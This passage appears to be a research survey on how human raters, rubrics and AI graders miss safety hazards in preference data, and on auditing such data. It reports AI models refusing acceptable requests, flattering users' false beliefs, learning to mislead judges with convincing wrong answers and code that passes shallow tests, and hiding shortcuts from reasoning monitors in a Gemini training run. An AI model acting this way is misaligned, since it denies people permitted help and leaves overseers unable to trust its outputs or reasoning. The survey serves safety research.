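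Mu and colleagues argue that raters without precise instructions fall back on their personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. But vague instructions don't fully explain the results in the table, because the raters who produced them had detailed guidelines and months of practice. The first model trained on their ratings refused every acceptable request in the test. The researchers traced this to too few examples where a refusal of an acceptable request ranked low, and had to correct the data. Careful raters can judge each response correctly and still produce a dataset that teaches a model to refuse too much.

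Rule-based rewards shift the work of noticing hazards from raters to the people who write and check the rules. If they leave out a proposition, the omission affects every response it should apply to, rather than the single comparison affected when a rater overlooks a hazard. The experimental policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so a question about canning beans would count as an ordinary request. The closest proposition is that the response is complete and accurate, which the grader could judge correctly only with knowledge of botulism.

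### When a model writes the rubric

Developers can also have a model write the criteria. In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues kept each grader the same and changed only its rubric. The seven graders were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-made rubrics than with model-made ones. The 27-point gap that Chen and colleagues cite in their survey comes from this comparison. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, picked the response that people preferred 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with its own rubric and 82.5% with a human-made one.

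The gap was widest for safety. Graders using model-made rubrics agreed with people on only 25–39% of the safety pairs, compared with 89–95% when they used human-made rubrics. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the model-made rubrics often led graders to prefer the wrong response. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria about when to refuse. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 80 safety pairs.

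The choice of rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asked what $120,000 in savings would become over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-made rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-made rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that had assumed 3%.

Generating more model-made rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two items from a human-made rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. A few minutes of an expert's time may therefore improve accuracy more than a lot of extra computation.

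These results probably exaggerate the gap on ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The preferences that counted as correct also came from people, so the human-made rubrics may have matched them partly because both reflected the same values. For safety policy, however, matching people's values is much of the purpose.

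*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, found that human-written rubrics did worst of three kinds when people compared rubrics for research questions. They won 28% of their comparisons, against 40% for ordinary model-made rubrics and 70% for rubrics produced by the researchers' own method. But people judged how useful and complete the rubrics looked, and a rubric can look thorough without leading to correct verdicts.

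An AI grader can reach a bad verdict even with a good rubric. In some RubricBench cases, the grader identified that a response failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In Yang and colleagues' legal tasks, AI graders also did worse with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons, so someone has to check both the rubric and how the grader applies it.

### Long transcripts and model reasoning

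Human checking takes much longer when an AI agent works through a task in many steps and leaves a long transcript. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people make 2,458 yes-or-no judgments, each on whether an output satisfied one rubric item. Research answers averaged 7,100 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and coding transcripts averaged 49,400. The average coding transcript is very roughly 37,000 words, or two and a half hours of ordinary reading.

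The labelling took about 500 person-hours, or around 12 minutes per question. Two groups answered every question and agreed 90.4% of the time. On a measure that gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied items, people scored 94.5 on research answers and 90.5 on coding transcripts, while the best AI graders scored 94.7 and 89.4. For narrow questions about long outputs, the best graders are therefore about as accurate as trained people. But the researchers had removed ambiguous items, and a grader answers only the questions someone has written. In one example, an agent correctly refused to reveal a password-like key but disclosed a confidential instruction in the process. The grader approved the response because of the refusal, although the question was about the instruction.

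Open-ended questions are much harder for people. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step at which an agent's failed attempt first went wrong. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. A safety reviewer with no specific question faces a similar search but doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

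Researchers have tried several ways to make this reading manageable:

- **Suggested errors.** The failed transcripts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages that might contain the error, and a person checked them.
- **Draft labels.** For *Failure as a Process* (2026), the same model drafted labels for 1,794 transcripts, but two people still reviewed each complete transcript.
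- **Verdicts beside the transcript.** Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) saw errors flagged by an AI grader as they read, and took about 20 to 30 minutes per transcript.
- **Neutral summaries.** The students in *LongRCA Bench* used AI summaries of what had happened, which left out any judgement about the cause.
- **A better display.** In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026) with eight people, a new transcript viewer raised accuracy on factual questions from 80% to 93% and saved time.

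The first three could lead people to neglect whatever the AI didn't flag, as the code reviewers did. Neutral summaries and better displays seem safer, although a summary can also leave out the important step. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by having people judge transcripts without seeing the AI grader's output, spending 8 to 12 minutes on each. However, its description of the reviewers' files mentions a model's evaluation, so it is unclear how independent their judgements were.

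Reading a model's reasoning can be difficult even when the text is much shorter. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven graduate students to read a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether its final answer would be safe. The students found this mentally tiring. Some received 100 training examples, which one student estimated would have taken 20 hours to study properly. Those students did worse than the ones who received no examples, apparently because they learned to rely on superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning.

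With only seven people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The task was also unusual, because the students had to predict an answer they couldn't see. But the reasoning was sometimes misleading. In one case, the model recognised that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't comply, then gave harmful instructions anyway. A simple classifier predicted the outcome better than either the students or GPT-4.1. It was trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, which the students couldn't have learned by reading for longer.

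## What models learn from the properties raters miss

When raters, critics and graders all overlook a hazard, the response that contains it can still win its comparison, and training then makes similar responses more common. How much more common depends on how many raters noticed the hazard and how strongly the developer optimizes for the resulting reward.

### How a missed hazard becomes a reward

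Suppose raters compare the friendly Response A, which recommends boiling the jars of green beans, with the stiff but safe Response B. Raters who notice the hazard choose B 95% of the time. The others go by tone and clarity, and choose B 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If a share s of raters notice, B's share of the votes is:

0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.65s

When 20% of raters notice, B gets 43% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so B's score ends up lower than A's by:

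ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28

The dangerous advice receives the higher reward even though nearly all the raters who noticed the danger voted against it. B receives an equal reward only when about 31% of raters notice the danger.

| Raters who notice the hazard | Votes for the safe response | Its score minus the dangerous response's score | Chance that most of five raters choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 16% |
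| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | 37% |
| 31% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 63% | +0.51 | 72% |
| 100% | 95% | +2.94 | over 99% |

The share of raters who must notice the hazard to break even depends on how attractive the dangerous response is. If raters who miss the hazard choose B, the safer response, only 10% of the time, 47% of raters have to notice it. If they choose B 45% of the time, 10% is enough.

The last column of the table assumes that the raters judge independently. As with the majority votes on rare hazards, a bigger panel worsens the effect of a widely shared oversight. With 20% noticing, the majority of a 25-rater panel chooses B only about 24% of the time, and the majority of a 101-rater panel about 8%. Random slips are less harmful in this respect, because they pull votes towards an even split but can't push them past it.

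Keeping only the majority verdict also exaggerates the lean toward A. A reward model trained on every individual vote puts A ahead by 0.28. Training on the majority verdicts of five-person panels widens the gap to 0.53, and using panels of 25 widens it to about 1.2. A developer who pays for several raters per pair should therefore keep all their votes.

A reward model learns from many pairs, though. Suppose the friendlier response contains the hazard in only half of them. In the other half, the safe response is also the friendlier one, so it gets 95% of the votes from raters who notice the hazard and 70% from the rest, or 75% altogether when 20% notice. A reward model can match the vote shares in both halves by giving 0.69 points for friendliness and 0.41 for safety. If every rater noticed the hazard, it would give 2.94 points for safety and none for friendliness, and if nobody noticed, it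 would give none for safety.

In a mixed dataset like this one, missed hazards teach the reward model to undervalue safety, but not to prefer dangerous responses. The outcome is worse if hazardous responses also tend to be more appealing, for example because warnings make a response longer and gloomier. The reward model then can't easily separate hazard from appeal, and may learn to give responses lower scores for including warnings.

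### Maximising a measure that leaves something out

The extreme case, in which safety is worth nothing, has a general theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about L different attributes of the world and an AI system that maximises a proxy, a stand-in measure that depends on only some of them. The person's true utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint limits what is possible:

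C(s) ≤ 0

Here s is the list of all L attributes. C also rises with each of them, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Suppose the system settles on a state in which an attribute omitted from the proxy is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the system could use to improve an attribute the proxy measures. That would raise the proxy, so the system hadn't finished maximising it. If the process settles at all, every omitted attribute must therefore end at its minimum. This would happen to safety even if the system had no hostility towards it, as long as safety was omitted and used resources that could raise the score.

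Training that rewards only appeal can improve responses at first and make them worse later. In a small example, a response has a points of appeal and b points of safety, with a² + b² ≤ 100, and its true value is a + b. It starts with 2.8 points of appeal and 9.6 of safety, for a total of 12.4. Training then raises appeal, the proxy, at every step. The total reaches 14 at 6 points of appeal and 8 of safety, and is 14 again at 8 and 6. Once appeal passes about 7.1, each extra point reduces safety by more than one point, so the total falls to 12.4 at 9.6 and 2.8, and to 10 at 10 and 0.

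Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only two of these. Utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Whichever two attributes the designers measure, people end up worse off than at the start.

The main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Pick any level of utility, however low. Under two conditions, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true utility down to that level or lower:

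- The set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

In the example about appeal and safety, safety cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. If safety could keep falling and each loss allowed a little more appeal, the total would have no lower limit.

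Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by how much of the budget that uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The first condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to both U and C and that increasing any attribute always raises C by at least some minimum rate. For example, the tenth reassuring phrase in a response adds much less than the first, but takes up space that could have held a warning. Without diminishing returns, the theorem can fail. If a point of appeal were always worth two points of safety and always required giving up only one, trading safety for appeal would always be worthwhile.

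### How far this applies to language models

A response can become more appealing without becoming less safe. It can be friendly and still recommend a pressure canner, and a more capable model can improve on both appeal and safety. Where the two don't conflict, training for appeal shouldn't reduce safety, but it doesn't increase it either. They conflict most when a warning takes up space, bores the reader or disappoints someone who hoped for an easier method.

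The theorem also describes a system that has pushed its proxy as far as it will go. Developers stop long before then, and they usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system which holds the omitted attributes constant can't do this kind of damage, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. The usual penalty is only a rough substitute, since it restrains all changes and not specifically the dangerous ones. It may do little to prevent a small edit that makes canning instructions dangerous, such as replacing "pressure canner" with "boiling water".

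A proxy may depend on every attribute, but in a simplified way. Preference feedback often produces such a proxy, because a few raters do notice the hazard. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy like this can still lead to bad outcomes if it trades attributes off at the wrong rate. If people place little value on even one of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to that state. In the paper's example, an AI system that runs a restaurant gives weight to both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

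Cross and colleagues are clear that this result shows only what can happen, not how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Slightly undervaluing safety can be almost harmless. In the example with a² + b² ≤ 100, training that gives safety three-quarters of its true weight ends at 8 points of appeal and 6 of safety, for a total value of 14, when the best possible total is about 14.1. If safety gets only a fifth of its true weight, training ends at about 9.8 and 2.0, for a total of 11.8, which is less than the 12.4 it started with. A developer may therefore not need every rater to notice every hazard, but does need enough raters to notice hazards for safety to keep a substantial weight.

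Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy during training. At each stage, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the system improve those a little, and then choose again. This guarantees an improvement as long as the steps are small and the system doesn't waste resources. If the system might waste resources, the guarantee fails, because it could destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in appeal. The only sure protection then is to switch it off immediately.

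This suggests revising a rating scheme's questions after each round of training to cover whatever has got worse. If developers reuse a form that never asked about safety, and raters rarely thought of it, the next round of ratings will repeat the omission. Developers first need to find out what got worse, using a test that doesn't depend on the same raters.

### When training amplifies flattery

Flattery of the user is a safety-relevant property that raters can easily reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one form of it, in which a model endorses a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. They work out when training makes this more common. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that grows with its reward:

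P_after(y) = P_before(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, β is how hard the developer trains, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the canning example, this effect can turn a modest preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose the model starts out giving Response A and Response B equally often, and the reward for A, the dangerous advice, is 0.28 higher. With β at 1, the model gives A 57% of the time, the same as A's share of the votes. With β at 5 it gives A 80% of the time, and with β at 10, 94%.

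For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a false belief, the change in its average frequency is:

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the responses the model gave before training. If flattering responses tend to have higher values of exp(βr) than the others, the covariance is positive and training increases flattery. If training is gentle, the condition is simply that flattering responses have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user.

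The model's original behavior also matters. If it almost never flatters users on some question, training has few flattering responses to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect practically disappears for a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But under strong training, the effect stays small only if flattery was very rare to begin with. With the same reward gap of 0.28 and β at 10, a response that the model originally gave 1% of the time would rise to about 14%.

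The reward gap comes only from raters' choices in pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair, then average them across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward favours agreement when this number is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average reward still favours agreement when the number is large enough compared with the error.

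This means reward can favour correction even if raters usually favour agreement, because a few blatant errors can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose the agreeing response gets 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs, and in the tenth it is so obviously wrong that it gets 1%. It wins about 54% of all votes, but its log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine ordinary pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, which favours correction.

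This protection disappears when training is stronger. Suppose all the correcting responses have the same reward, and the model starts out agreeing with the user half the time. Very gentle training makes agreement slightly less common. Stronger training, with β at 5, makes the model drop the blatantly wrong response and favor the nine subtly wrong ones, and it agrees with the user about 87% of the time. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have expected an improvement. Raters who catch only obvious errors can therefore leave subtler ones in the model.

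Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour responses that agree with the user. A rater may know that the user is wrong but still choose the more supportive response, or she may share the user's misconception and choose the response that matches it. Better information would help only in the second case. If shared misconceptions matter a lot, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as ordinary chatbot users do. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

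They measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, a model followed instructions to write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Several public reward models then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

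That share is large, but correction still earned the higher reward on most questions. The responses came from explicit instructions, so they may differ from the ones a model would give naturally. The experiment also doesn't identify where the lean came from, because it measured reward models and not raters, and a reward model can go wrong even when its training data are good.

The researchers next tested whether the reward's lean toward agreement predicts the model's behaviour. For each question, they had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, flattery became more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

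A developer could cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops flattery from rising above its original level:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. If the agreeing responses don't have the higher average, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. They prove that the penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. A developer who applies it needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. When someone believes that boiling makes jarred beans safe, the raters missed that this belief is false. Like the safety limit that Dai and colleagues used, the penalty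 can only act on a problem that someone has identified.

### Wrong answers that become harder to reject

Models may also learn to produce errors that people are less likely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this. It used two models of about seven billion parameters each, much weaker than those in use now. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which was which.

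Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a reading question was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows the false positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training | Increase in percentage points |
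|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, from votes on Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The outputs barely became more accurate, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress.

People tried at least as hard with the trained models as with the untrained ones. They earned $3 for a correct judgement of a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds vs. 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the answers had changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments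 were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or picked selectively was more convincing.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and its incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The untrained model's program still looked worse to the person checking it because it usually failed the first simple test.

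Time pressure explains only part of this. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,750 words), so nobody could read it properly in three minutes. With an hour, people might have rejected many more of the wrong answers. But the first reward in the table was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, and training on those judgements still produced answers that misled the later judges. So removing the time limit when collecting preference feedback may not be enough.

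The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because no human judged the outputs during that training. The researchers had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's judgements nearly as well as the people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 vs. 0.63). It imitates a hurried rater reasonably well, but a real rater might also have objected to the unreadable code.

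The models could have become more misleading without aiming to mislead anyone, so the paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than its results support. The untrained reading model often argued badly, and training that made all its arguments more coherent would also make the wrong ones more persuasive. Either way, a polished wrong answer is harder to reject, so the effect is much the same for someone relying on the ratings. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the main problem is the reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

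The researchers tested a possible remedy, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations. This kind of classifier had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this study. Success at catching deliberately trained deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method can catch errors that a model has learned to make convincing through ordinary training.

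### Penalising a model for what it writes

Automatic penalties can have a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty did not come from human raters, so the case isn't direct evidence about preference feedback.

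Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used terms connected with them. Features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

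These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts did rise by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% would then mostly reflect the model writing less about its shortcuts rather than admitting to far fewer of them. Either way, someone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

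Google relies on reading its models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor this reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative.

Human raters could create the same kind of pressure on the final response. Suppose Response A includes an admission that its author hasn't checked the canning time against a reliable source, and raters mark it down for sounding unsure. The model can raise its score by finding the right time or by deleting the admission. Deleting it is easier, and a rater who can't verify the time will reward both changes equally.

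## Checking finished preference data for neglected safety properties

A developer can check preference data for problems like this before training a model on it. The raters have usually moved on to other work by then, so the developer has to infer from their choices what they rewarded. An audit can follow six steps:

1. Find out which properties differ between the paired responses.
2. Estimate which of these properties predict the raters' choices.
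3. Compare the results with the priorities the developer intended.
4. Read some of the pairs behind any surprising result.
5. Relabel or remove pairs in which a harmful response won.
6. Train a model on the corrected data and test it.

### Finding the properties that differ

An audit based on a developer's own list of properties would miss any problem that nobody had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, generate the list automatically. They use an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtract the numbers for one response in each pair from those for the other. Next, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from a few building blocks called features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four for any one pair. This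 limit encourages each feature to represent a single recognisable difference, such as whether a response uses emojis.

A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

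None of this requires any ratings, so a developer can find out what a set of responses can be used to measure before paying anyone to compare them. For two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to have conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model instructed to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as how much they discussed the environment. PRISM is therefore the better dataset for learning what people think of refusals.

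### Estimating which properties win

The second step is a regression that predicts the rater's choice from one feature at a time:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts the choice when the length difference is held fixed. Refusals tend to be short and many raters like long responses, so without ℓ in the formula, a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals.

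Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than the other response. The table shows some of their results for Arena (also called LMArena) and Anthropic's 2022 data.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
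| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| Anthropic | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |

The two datasets reward nearly opposite behaviour towards harmful requests, so mixing them may give a model contradictory training signals. Anthropic's raters penalised compliance with violent or illegal requests, but also penalised expressions of uncertainty. A model trained on their choices could learn to sound confident when it is uncertain.

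These figures are correlations, so voters may have rejected refusals for something else they tend to share, such as a preachy tone. The features achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. The audit therefore misses most of what predicts raters' choices in Anthropic's data.

More seriously for safety, 32 features can't isolate a hazard that appears in one pair in a thousand. An embedding model may also represent the difference between "boil for 40 minutes" and "use a pressure canner" as a small change of wording. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers too, so their results provide little evidence about how raters treat factual errors. This kind of audit can reveal that people reward harmful compliance, but a clean result is no evidence that they noticed bad canning advice. To check that, a developer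 would have to search the data for advice on preserving food and ask an expert to read it.

### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones

An average over all requests can hide a safety preference. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one refusal. In 50 pairs the request is harmful, and the refusal wins 35 times. In the other 50 the request is innocent, and the refusal wins 15 times. Refusals win 50 of the 100 pairs overall, so the audit would find no effect, even though the raters sensibly favored refusals only when the request was harmful. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report something similar in Anthropic's data, where features such as refusal and toxicity had weak effects on their own but mattered in combination.

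The Arena result has the opposite problem, since some of the 31 points could come from voters who rightly rejected an unnecessary refusal. Movva and colleagues confirmed that the feature was strongest in pairs where one response correctly refused a toxic request, but the average also includes pairs where it was weaker.

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by sorting the requests. A language model describes the skill each request calls for, and a clustering algorithm arranges similar skills in a tree, from broad categories down to single requests. The researchers ranked 64 models by Arena votes within each category and looked for categories where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. In a category about communication on sensitive subjects, two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended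 to prefer the models that complied.

Zeng and colleagues then used a moderation tool to find pairs with one toxic and one non-toxic response. Across the whole dataset, the toxic response won 50.9% of these pairs and the non-toxic one 28.0%, with the rest tied. In the sensitive category, the figures were 86.8% and 2.6%. Those percentages match 33 and 1 out of 38 pairs, so the result for that category may rest on very few votes. The moderation tool may also miss a lot of toxic text, which would put some pairs in the wrong group.

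### Checking a fixed list of traits

A developer who already has specific concerns can use a prepared list. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have an AI model mark which response in each pair shows more of each of 40 traits. Six of these concern safety, including whether a response suggests illegal activities or contains less harmful information. The researchers then compare the marks with people's choices and calculate a score for each trait:

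strength = relevance × κ

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two responses. κ measures how often people choose the response with more of the trait in those pairs. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they do half the time, and −1 if they never do.

This score suits common traits better than rare hazards. If responses differ in length in 80% of pairs and people choose the longer one 60% of the time, κ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.16. If one response refuses in 5% of pairs and people choose it only 10% of the time, κ is −0.8 but the strength is −0.04. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, the actual strengths were 0.16 for being more verbose and −0.05 for refusing. A developer who sorted traits by strength might conclude that voters hardly care about refusals, so for safety it is better to look at relevance and κ separately.

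The AI's marks are also less reliable for properties that people find hard to judge. Two of the researchers marked ten traits in 101 pairs to compare their marks with the AI's. When both the researchers and the AI marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena voters favour responses the AI rates as more factually correct (a strength of 0.11), but this is weak evidence that voters notice errors. The AI also tended to rate longer, better-formatted responses as more correct, so voters may partly be favouring length and formatting.

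### Comparing the results with the intended priorities

Developers should write down their priorities before they see the results, including which requests each priority applies to. For example, they could write that refusing to help plan a burglary should count in a response's favor and refusing to explain pressure canners should count against it. A priority like "responses should be safe" is too vague to check.

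Audits should also check important subgroups. They can test whether raters reward agreement with a user's mistake, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gave reasons to suspect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and used an AI grader to compare how far the preferred and rejected responses validated the user. The results weaken the idea that raters generally prefer validation, since any such preference was limited to particular combinations of claims, users and instructions. A dataset could therefore look balanced overall and still reward flattery in conversations about, say, medical fears.

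Surprising results should be checked against the underlying pairs. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters objected to the subject being raised where it was irrelevant. People had asked for formal outfit ideas or help with building a website, and the losing response lectured them about sustainability. The raters were right to object, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

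Reading examples can also reveal errors that raters didn't cause. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that affected which response counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Relabelling, retraining and testing

Movva and colleagues tested whether correcting a small number of choices would make a reward model safer. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal was marked "chosen". These pairs were a very small share of the data, which came from two releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. They then trained reward models with and without the change and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25% on the safety questions.

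The original reward model scored 8.9% on safety, which means it favoured unsafe responses. After the researchers flipped the 1,000 worst labels, the score rose to 46.2%. The 37% gain reported in the paper's abstract is an increase in percentage points, and the new score is about five times the original. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

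The same votes also affect which models appear best. When the researchers recalculated Arena's ratings with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Deleting the pairs reduces how much the reward model is trained to favour compliance, while flipping their labels trains it to prefer the responses the voters rejected. Flipping is reasonable for clear dangers, but it overrides people's views on contested matters such as explicit fiction, so someone should decide which categories to flip. Selecting pairs by a feature's strength also risks flipping some that the voters judged correctly. Having a person read the selected pairs first would be safer, and reading 1,000 pairs at two minutes each takes only about 33 hours.

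An AI grader could do this faster, but it may have the opposite bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did.

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change what the model learns from them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compare four ways of doing this:

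- removing the examples or words that teach the unwanted trait
- subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly a response shows the trait
- pushing the model's internal activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it
- adding an instruction that asks for the trait during training, then removing the instruction afterwards

In one study, researchers rewrote 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, then tried four methods of preventing the model from learning them. All four could substantially reduce the traits, but removing individual words was less reliable for broad traits.

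Bhalla and colleagues also found that training on Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, made a model less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. The final test should therefore compare the new model with both the model before preference training and a model trained on the uncorrected data.

That test should also include harmless requests. Lyu (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained a model on 465 preference pairs that an AI model and a set of written rules had labelled. The trained model refused 85% of toxic requests, but also 41% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. A developer who tested only toxic requests would have missed this serious problem.

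### Did voters overlook the harm or not mind it?

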